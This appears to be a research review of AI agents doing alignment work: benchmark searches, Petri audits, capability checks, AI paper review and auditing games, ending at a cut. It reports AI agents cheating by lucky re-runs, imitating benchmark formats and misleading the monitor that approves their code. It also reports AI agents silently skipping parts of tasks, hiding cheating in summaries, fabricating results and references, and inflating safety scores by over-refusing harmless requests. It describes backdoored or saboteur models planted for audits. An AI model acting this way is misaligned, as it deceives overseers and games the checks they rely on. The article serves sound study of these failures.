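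Many of the high scores came from refusing more. A model can score well by refusing every request, so these teams had an extra check that rejected methods for refusing too many harmless ones. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods had closed more headroom than the accepted ones: 80.1% against 28.6% on HarmBench, and 95.2% against 43.1% on StrongREJECT. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required at least 58%.

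Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should improve as many benchmarks as possible, because nobody can easily tell in advance which ones will produce a general fix. The evidence supports using more than one benchmark, but it doesn't separate the effect of having more benchmarks from the effect of the geometric mean, since a team with one benchmark has neither.

### The Petri audit

Petri is an open-source tool for behavioural audits. For each failure, Chen and colleagues wrote an instruction describing the behaviour to look for, and the auditor talked to the tested model for one, three or five turns. The judge uses a scale from 1 (safe) to 10. In the jailbreak audit, a clear refusal scores 1, partial help with a harmful request 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help 8 to 10. The judge is also instructed not to reward a model for refusing harmless requests.

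The agents' methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length, and also on the larger models. Nobody used Petri scores to choose a method in the main experiment, so selection did not inflate them as it does the best of 150 benchmark scores. The audit is not fully independent, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, and it may share some blind spots with Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents. The instructions also named the same behaviours as the benchmarks.

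Chen and colleagues then checked how well the benchmark score predicts the audit score. For deception and prompt injection, they ranked all methods that had passed the capability check with a positive score, and audited four of them with 100 three-turn conversations each:

| Method's position in the ranking | Deception audit (lower is safer) | Prompt injection audit (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
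| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The lowest-ranked deception method made the model worse than no training, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. The middle-ranked methods achieved most of the improvement. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved 6.2 of the winner's 6.6 points of improvement. For deception, the winner did slightly worse than the middle method, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.9 points, so either could be better.

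Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for the levelling-off. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, the small models may be behaving about as safely as they can, or returns may be steady but look flat on this scale. Selection noise could also explain it, because the highest scores owe more to luck than those in the middle. Results from four methods on two failures can't settle the question. Still, a team that stopped halfway up the leaderboard would have lost little by this measure.

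The benchmarks and the audit agree more closely on prompt injection than on deception. For prompt injection, the winner closed 79% of the headroom on the benchmarks and about 86% on the audit, if we treat an audit score of 1 as perfect. For deception, the figures are 82% and about 28%. The scales are not equivalent, since Petri scores a hostile conversation by its worst moment while a benchmark averages over questions. Even so, the benchmark alone would suggest that the deception problem was mostly solved, whereas the audited model still averaged 5.7 out of 10.

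Benchmark and audit results differed more sharply in another experiment. Chen and colleagues reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with a judge that approved only ideas it found surprising. The new sycophancy method beat the original on the benchmarks but was less safe on Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. The new power seeking method matched the original on the benchmarks but was far safer on Petri. So the benchmark scores didn't determine which of two good methods would do better in the audit.

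### How the agents raised their scores

The agents mostly refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one answer over another. Searches usually gained about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues tested whether the training data or the training objective mattered more. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 6.0% of the headroom with public datasets and 4.5% with any data they liked, including data the model generated itself. Allowing a KL penalty measured against a frozen copy of the model raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, the agents reached 26.4%, mainly by also using *activation steering*, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. They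 steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and trained the model to match it.

Collaboration and background reading may also help. In another set of sycophancy runs, teams without the shared forum closed 17.1% of the headroom, against 23.3% for the normal set-up. Teams without internet access closed 29.4% with a literature review prepared before the run and 20.7% without one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these gaps, so the order could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues did not test the methods from the training-objectives experiment on the hidden benchmark or Petri, so that experiment shows only what helps an agent raise its measured score.

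### What the capability check can detect

Every method also had to pass a *capability check*, because a repair is of little use if it ruins the model. The check used 300 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its answer. A method failed if its 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

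This rule can miss quite large losses. With 200 questions and a score of around 70%, each interval extends more than six points either way, so the two intervals separate only if the measured score drops by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put this threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points and acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged. If a method really lowered instruction-following from 70% to 60%, the check would detect the drop at most about a quarter of the time.

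All ten winning methods passed the capability checks, although instruction-following scores fell in every one, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about one time in a thousand. This argument is a little weaker because the ten teams used only five base models and so shared some starting measurements. General knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of the ten, while maths scores fell by 10 points for reward hacking and by 5 for social bias.

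Instruction-following may have suffered most because models trained to ignore added pressure also learned to ignore anything else added to a question, including a harmless request about format. The agent warned of this risk in its write-up of the winning deception method. It tried to prevent the problem by training on pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and on examples where the model should obey a format request. The method was still among the five with the largest falls.

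Testers could have made the check more sensitive without adding questions by comparing the models prompt by prompt, since both answer the same 200 prompts. Suppose the trained model fails 30 prompts that the original passed and passes 10 that the original failed. Its score falls by ten points, a drop the existing rule would probably accept. But if training had made no difference, a split this uneven among the 40 changed prompts would occur only about 0.2% of the time. This test would reject a few harmless methods by chance, but a team with 150 candidates can do without them.

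In the blog version, Chen and colleagues claim that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, while Anthropic's summary for a wider audience describes fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities". The blog version is closer to the evidence, which covers only the three kinds of ability that the check measured.

### Cheating by the agents

Of the 39 methods that the monitor flagged for cheating, 26 were re-runs of an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Re-running is tempting because the total score is a geometric mean, which a little luck on the weakest benchmark can raise a lot. Ten methods imitated the format of a benchmark, and eight included attempts to mislead the monitor that had to approve their code. Some methods fell into more than one of these categories.

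Only one of the 39 flagged methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None of the 39 became a reported result. Cheating therefore doesn't seem to explain the main findings, unless the monitor missed many cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

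### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people, however, never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while each team of agents typically tried more than 150 methods and kept the best. This probably hurt the human results a lot. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a single trial run might have revealed the problem in time to fix it. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't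 treat it as a direct comparison.

The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares averages or best results. On deception, six researchers' ideas closed 20% of the headroom on average, against 85% for the agents' best methods across several runs. But according to Anthropic, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, which suggests the human proposal closed between 60% and 70%. At their core, both methods train the model to answer under pressure as it would without it.

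Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. In 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea, agents did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas made the search more varied for the first 20 or so methods, but then the agents converged as usual. All the agents had read a review of the published literature, so these runs show only that one more human idea added little to what people had already written.

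### Ten failures at once

A team that works on one failure might make another worse without noticing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two longer searches on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each, twelve agents worked for a week on a partly different list of ten failures. Separate benchmarks for ten failures would have required 30 to 50 tests per method, so the agents worked directly on a Petri audit of 548 conversations.

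With ten failures, the ordinary geometric mean becomes impractical, because one failure that doesn't improve reduces the whole score to zero. Chen and colleagues used this instead:

score = (share of the ten failures that improved) × (geometric mean of the headroom closed on those that improved)

A method that closes 40% of the headroom on five failures and none on the other five scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the same as a method that closes 20% on all ten.

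New checks rejected models that wrote nonsense, got significantly worse on any of the ten failures, or more often than before mentioned being in a test or refused harmless requests. The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger one. Models very rarely got significantly worse on an individual failure, so the agents weren't simply exchanging one problem for another.

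The results showed a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0%, more than twice the winner's score, but the refusal check rejected it. That check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on this model. On the larger model, it was involved in all 12 cases where a rejected method outscored the winner. Without the refusal check, both searches would have ended with models that looked much safer but were less willing to help.

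Both winners barely passed the refusal check. The smaller model's result was at the limit, and the larger model's cleared it by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. After hundreds of attempts, the method with the highest accepted score is likely to use nearly all the loss a check allows. This may also help explain why so many winners in the main experiment lost almost as much instruction-following ability as the capability check allowed.

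### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

All the models so far were weaker than the agents that repaired them. A company that relies on automated researchers may instead need a current model to help align a stronger successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. Epoch AI's index of general capability rates the early version only slightly higher, at 158 compared with 156 for Sonnet 5.

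Sonnet 5 could choose the training data but not the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The best solution used about 2,400 examples, which Chen and colleagues compare with about 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an open model, and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Those projects started from other models, and Chen and colleagues caution that the 2,400 figure covers only the ten failures they measured. The early Opus 4.8 had also already been trained on some alignment data, so the result did not come from the 2,400 examples alone.

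The 65% comes from Petri, the audit that guided the search. In the main experiment, agents worked on benchmarks and Petri provided a separate test, but here Chen and colleagues report no hidden benchmark or second audit for the winner. The best of 50 attempts will have had some luck, but the larger risk is that Sonnet 5 found training data suited to this auditor's scenarios and this judge's scoring. The released model's 72% presumably didn't come from a search against the same audit, so comparing the two figures favours the agent.

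Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more awareness of being tested. These checks block two obvious ways to inflate the score, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The trial is fair evidence that an agent can quickly raise an audit score on a model about as capable as itself, but much weaker evidence that the resulting model was nearly as well aligned as the released Opus 4.8. To test that, Anthropic could give both models to a different auditor and judge, use scenarios that Sonnet 5 never received scores on, and add any hidden benchmarks from the main experiment that are still hard enough. The deception results suggest that this test could give a quite different answer. There, one method closed 82% of the gap on the measure the agents were trying to improve, but only about 28% on a measure they were not trying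 to improve.

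## Judging open-ended research by expert reading and replication

Every agent in the experiments so far had a benchmark or audit score to raise. Much safety research, including the experiment by Baker and colleagues on hidden cheating, has no such score. People can judge this work by asking experts to read it, marking it against a *rubric* (a list of criteria), giving it to an AI judge, or trying to replicate the result.

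Expert reading and replication provide different information about research. A paper is *accepted* if reviewers think it is good enough to publish. A result is *reproducible* if someone who repeats the work gets the same result. A claim is *true* if it describes the world correctly. None of these guarantees the others. For example, if a scoring program has a bug, everyone who runs it gets the same wrong number. Reviewers also reject true claims that everyone in the field already knows.

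### Code that passes tests but fails review

In software, people can compare automatic tests with expert judgement of the same work. Programmers propose a change to a shared program in a *pull request*, and its maintainers decide whether to merge it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all the original programmers' tests in 38% of attempts.

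METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a person would take to do the whole task.

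Four pull requests are too few to establish a rate. Even if half of all code that passes the tests were ready to merge, all four in a sample would be unready about one time in 16. METR (2026) therefore ran a larger study, in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the tests. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passed.

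To measure that noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a 34% rate becomes 50%. On average, acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Because the 68% comes from only 47 changes, it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include.

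The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The maintainers rejected some changes for untidy code, which matters less in a research experiment than in a program that hundreds of people maintain. They rejected others because the changes broke something else or failed to fix the problem. These failures are more worrying for safety research, where an experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing.

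### What conference reviewers see

In ordinary peer review, a conference sends a paper to several researchers in the field. Each spends a few hours reading it, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and gives it a score. A committee then decides whether to accept the paper. Reviewers mostly judge the manuscript. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tells them to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. A careless or dishonest author could therefore report an experiment that never ran, or the best of 20 runs as if it were the only one.

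Reviewers also often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. For example, if each committee accepts 25 out of 100 papers, they might have only 12 or 13 accepted papers in common.

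*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a small blind-review test of The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers. The system's developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. The workshop accepted one paper, which ranked in the top 45% of submissions, and rejected the other two.

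That is an achievement, and the developers were right to report the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues object that because AI papers are cheap to produce, other developers could submit many and report only those that are accepted. If a weak paper has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### Two unpublished research questions

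Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the exact question better than a conference referee would, so they found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. The researchers behind each paper wrote down a central question from it without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then had six days to answer the question in a paper of its own, with $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics processors and full internet access. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published one. The researchers then graded the agent's paper as if for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

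One of the questions came from the UK's AI Security Institute and bears directly on safety. It was whether a model's personas, its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

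Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the five-day deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The researchers rejected both papers. The personas paper got 2 out of 6 overall and the TabPFN paper got 1, the lowest possible score. The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the personas paper's originality.

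David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had chosen its five traits arbitrarily, and noted that its results didn't extend to ten traits. The agent had trained models on small sets of texts typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words, which Africa called potentially circular. The paper also conceded that changing the weights worked no better than steering the model's internal activity, so he couldn't see what the new method was for.

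Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. The alarm it proposed instead largely repeated earlier methods. That alarm beat two competing methods on artificially altered data, but the agent had written its own version of one instead of using the public code. On real data, the alarm did much worse, and the paper didn't compare it with the competing methods.

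The agents' records help explain these failures. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A separate reviewing agent rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human reviewers, but its reviews listed serious faults together with minor ones. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. Both finished with more than half of their credits unspent.

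To test whether better agent software would help, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a suitable real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also used up its credits in just over two days.

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents fail at such research. If agents succeeded on 70% of similar questions, they would still fail both of two randomly chosen ones 9% of the time. The case studies are more useful for showing how the agents failed, since the same problems appeared on different questions and with a different model. They also show that current agents can keep a research project running for days. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors.

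Bias is a more serious concern. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the questions their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Africa remarked, in a side note he said he wouldn't put in a formal review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own team's paper. A reviewer making that comparison might underrate a good but different answer. Several of the organisers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon escape human control. But a circular measure is a fault whichever approach a reviewer prefers, and Kirgis and colleagues published the full reviews.

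The TabPFN paper also shows why acceptance and truth should be judged separately. Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent had also supplied code to reproduce its results. So the narrow finding was probably true and reproducible, but the broad conclusion didn't follow from it.

This kind of review is expensive. Analysing the agents' logs took the team over a hundred hours, according to its summary in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in its experiment on alignment failures, that would cost at least $15,000, far more than the agents spent on model credits.

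### A rubric that a weak paper can satisfy

A rubric lists what a good paper should contain and assigns points to each item. A marker checks each item and adds up the points. Writing a good rubric takes expertise, but applying it takes little effort. Markers who use the same rubric should also agree more often than reviewers who each choose their own criteria.

Adding up points for the parts of an experiment can hide a failure of the whole, though. In *EXP-Bench*, Kon et al. (2026) had agents redo experiments from 51 published papers. The agents scored 20% to 35% on individual aspects such as the design or the code, but only 0.5% of their experiments were complete and ran. If an experiment had five parts, for example, each with an independent 35% chance of being right, all five would be right about 0.5% of the time. The results were first released in 2025, so they are weak evidence about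 current agents, but the arithmetic still applies.

A paper can also satisfy every item and still be wrong. In a made-up example from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, an agent trains a copy of a model on texts in which people admit doubts and mistakes. It subtracts the original weights from the new weights and calls the difference an "honesty direction". The agent's paper claims that adding this difference makes a model more honest, and measures honesty by how often answers contain phrases such as "I may be wrong".

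| Rubric item | What the weak paper contains |
|---|---|
| A clear, testable claim | Adding the direction makes the model more honest |
| A measured effect on behaviour | Answers with such a phrase rise from 5% to 40% |
| A control | A random change to the weights, of equal size, leaves the figure at 5% |
| Repeated results | The same rise with five seeds and in three models |
| Limitations and code | A full page of limitations and a working script |

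The paper gets full marks, but the models may only have learned to use particular phrases. The control is too easy to beat, because a random change to the weights would hardly ever make a model use those phrases. Africa raised similar problems with the personas paper. He noted that its word count was circular and that it compared its directions with random ones but not with the effect of training on ordinary instructions.

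As a better control, the experimenters could train another copy of the model on texts that attach the same phrases to lies. If its answers also contain the phrases 40% of the time, the measure can't distinguish honesty from a habit of using them. They could then test both copies on the MASK deception benchmark. If the supposedly honest copy lies as often as the original model, the claim is false.

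The rubric's author could add this control for the next paper, but someone has to think of the problem first, and an agent that knows the rubric can tailor its paper to it. An expert reader can object to a problem that nobody thought to include in the rubric.

### AI judges and what they can see

An AI judge costs much less than an expert. Kirgis and colleagues used two free reviewing services and one that charged about $60 per review.

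People often find AI reviews helpful, but a review can give an author useful suggestions without showing whether the paper is good. AAAI, a large AI conference, provided AI reviews alongside human ones and generated all the AI reviews in less than a day. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in 5,834 survey responses, participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, point out that the participants also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors.

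AI judges' scores are less reliable. Baumann and colleagues compared AI and human scores for papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference. The AI judges' scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, but at 0.49 with each other. If the judges share a bias, averaging more of their scores won't remove it. Human scores averaged 4.3, while judges based on Claude models averaged 6.1 and those based on GPT models averaged 7.3. The AI judges also gave papers higher scores after a language model had rewritten them without improving the science.

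*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a platform for papers by people and AI systems, reports closer agreement, with a correlation of 0.43 between AI scores and experts' decisions. The platform's AI reviewers gave AI-written papers lower average scores than human-written ones, both among papers the experts accepted and among those they rejected. This counts against a general preference for AI writing, but the AI-written papers may have been weaker. The comparison also doesn't show whether a judge favours papers written by its own underlying model.

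Judges might also favour papers that agree with what they already believe. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models this possible bias mathematically but does not measure it. In its model, an AI referee that rarely accepts dissenting papers will filter out the correct ones whenever its own answer is wrong.

The judge's access to the underlying work matters too. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. An AI judge that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between the averages for human papers that ICLR had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59).

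Those close averages show how poorly this judge distinguished good papers from bad. It favoured accepting 76% of the papers ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those ICLR had rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favourable review from this judge would raise the chance that ICLR had accepted a paper from 32% to only about 41%.

Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers inspect each paper together with its code and logs, and checked the results themselves:

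| Agent | Average score from manuscript alone | Change when reviewers saw code and logs | Papers with results that didn't match the files | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

The second set of scores came from different reviewers with different instructions, so the extra access may not explain the whole drop. The mismatches are stronger evidence, because a reported number either agrees with the output file or doesn't. A judge that reads only the manuscript cannot find them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

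### Overselling unfinished work

An agent's own report influences both human and AI reviewers. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes seeing this with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier paper and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

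He had a similar experience when several agents worked on the same problem in parallel. He asked a model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had got its high score by cheating, but the model didn't make this clear until he asked. AI reviewers sometimes accepted misleading write-ups even after he told them what kind of cheating to look for. On some types of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

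Greenblatt gives agents unusually difficult tasks and lets them work alone for long periods, so his experience may not be typical. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks. But he thinks it will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer, such as much of conceptual safety research.

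Unfinished work can have more ordinary causes. Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest actions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite of overselling. Their main agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. Nguyen thought the TabPFN paper sometimes overstated its limitations. Helper agents invented or misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each one. Those instructions and the newer model may each explain part of the difference from Greenblatt's experience. Neither account gives a general rate of overselling. Asking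 an agent directly what it left out takes little effort, though it may not answer truthfully.

### Repeating the work

Replication can take several forms. The easiest is to rerun the original code on the same data. This would catch many of the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found, but it would also repeat any bug, and a dishonest author could write a script that prints the expected numbers. A second team can instead write its own code from the paper's description, which exposes bugs and unreported choices. The most demanding form is to test the claim with new data, new models and a different measure.

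The honesty paper would pass the first two tests, because its script works and a team that followed its description would also find that the model admits doubt more often. Only a different measure, such as MASK, would show that the model lies as often as before.

A successful replication is weaker evidence when the second team may share the first team's errors. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a replication confirms 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A successful replication then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 94%. If half of the false claims depend on a flawed measure that the second team also uses, and 80% of those claims are therefore confirmed too, a successful replication raises the probability only to about 65%.

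The resources needed for replication depend mostly on the experiment. Repeating a half-hour training run on a small model takes little compute, while repeating work on a large commercial model may be possible only inside the company that owns it. AI agents can reduce the labour. Kirgis and colleagues cite their own recent work, in which leading models reproduced published research far better than models could two years earlier. However, if the replicating agent uses the same model that wrote the original paper, it may choose the same flawed measure. One precaution is to give the agent only the claim and have it choose a measure before it sees how the paper tested the claim.

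## Measuring AI systems that audit and review other AI systems

When an AI agent checks papers or searches transcripts for cheating, people can easily count its alerts, but not the serious faults it missed.

### Precision, recall and rare faults

*Precision* is the share of alerts that point to a real fault. *Recall* is the share of real faults that trigger an alert. Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain serious misconduct. It catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones, which makes 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. Recall is 90%, but precision is only about 8%, so about 11 of every 12 alerts that people investigate will be false.

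Precision is low here because misconduct is rare. If 10,000 of the transcripts contained misconduct, the same monitor would raise 9,000 true alerts and 900 false ones, for a precision of 91%. Developers who test a monitor on a collection with many such transcripts will therefore overestimate its precision in ordinary use.

A second monitor could re-read the 1,089 alerts. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 89%, but the two monitors together would miss 19 bad transcripts, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone.

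The company can measure precision by having people read all the alerts. To measure recall, it would also need to know how many of the 98,911 unflagged transcripts are bad. In this example there are ten, and someone who read 1,000 unflagged transcripts at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding one.

Measuring recall against the pooled findings of many reviewers can still overstate it. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of results from people and language models that had screened papers for a literature review. Together, the sets contained 316 eligible papers. Seven of these appeared in only one set, and each was found by a person or a human team. But the researchers could confirm a paper as eligible only if at least one of their four original screening procedures had put it forward. If all four missed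 a paper, it isn't among the 316, and every reviewer's recall looks better than it was.

### Auditing games

Testers can measure a monitor's recall on faults they plant themselves. If they add 20 bad transcripts to the set it reviews and it flags 12 of them, its recall on the planted ones is 60%. In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it.

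In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams of researchers tried to discover a model's hidden aim. The aim was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, and three of the teams discovered it. A team can play a given game only once, because afterwards its members know the answer. AI agents can start again with no memory of earlier attempts, so experimenters can run the same game with them many times and measure whether a new tool helps.

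That July, Anthropic described three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The first investigates a model in depth, using conversations, searches of training data and tools that read the model's internal activity. It won the original game in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when a further agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs. The second writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but with some loss of precision, since people had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts.

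Only the original game was available, so Anthropic used it both to develop the investigator agent and to test it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of games, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in all.

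The auditor in *AuditBench* is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, one run | Find the hidden aim in the original game | 13% |
| The same, with many runs pooled | Find the hidden aim in the original game | 42% |
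| Anthropic's test-writing agent | Write a test that separates models with and without a named behaviour | 88% |
| Anthropic's conversation agent | Find ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| *AuditBench* agent, conversation only | Find the behaviour in ten guesses | 35.5% |
| *AuditBench* agent with the best tool | Find the behaviour in ten guesses | 58.0% |
| *AuditBench* agent on the hardest type of model, average over tools | Find the behaviour in ten guesses | 22.2% |

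The auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so stronger auditors may do better. The comparisons between tools will probably hold up better than the success rates. With the best tool, a helper model writes many text openings, and the audited model continues them outside its usual chat format. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool.

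Agents also missed flaws when they had the evidence. One model became wildly enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries from Petri, the behavioural audit tool, described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. With Petri's summaries, agents found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them. But they found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, because they followed Petri's leads and explored less for themselves. Testing a tool alone can therefore overstate how well the audits that use it will perform.

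### False alarms and leaks

Allowing an auditor ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones tests recall but not precision. An auditor that reports a problem in every model could score quite well. To measure false alarms, experimenters need models with nothing planted in them. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. It correctly concluded that there was none only 49% of the time under one prompt and 53% under another. If one model in 100 had a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor flagged 90% of the flawed models but also half of the sound ones, fewer than one in 50 of the models it flagged would be flawed.

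People can do better when they work with an agent, at least on easy cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a blind test of five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and accused neither of the harmless models. This is encouraging, but with only two harmless models in the test, an auditor who wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

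An AI auditor might also find a planted flaw by looking for where the experimenters put it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes precautions against this. GPT-6 Astra had to find flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes, and it could only send them inputs through a calculator tool. Error messages left out anything that might reveal the flaw. A program flagged every attempt to look inside the tool, and the experimenters read each one.

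Planted faults can also show when an AI reviewer is the wrong choice. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a test with 553 faults planted in the claims of two research papers. Two AI judges caught 62% and 58% of them, while an ordinary program that checked the claims against the recorded evidence caught them all and raised no false alarms on the original claims. Two papers are a narrow sample, and such a program can only check properties that someone has specified. Where such a check exists, though, there is little reason to rely on an AI judge.

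### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

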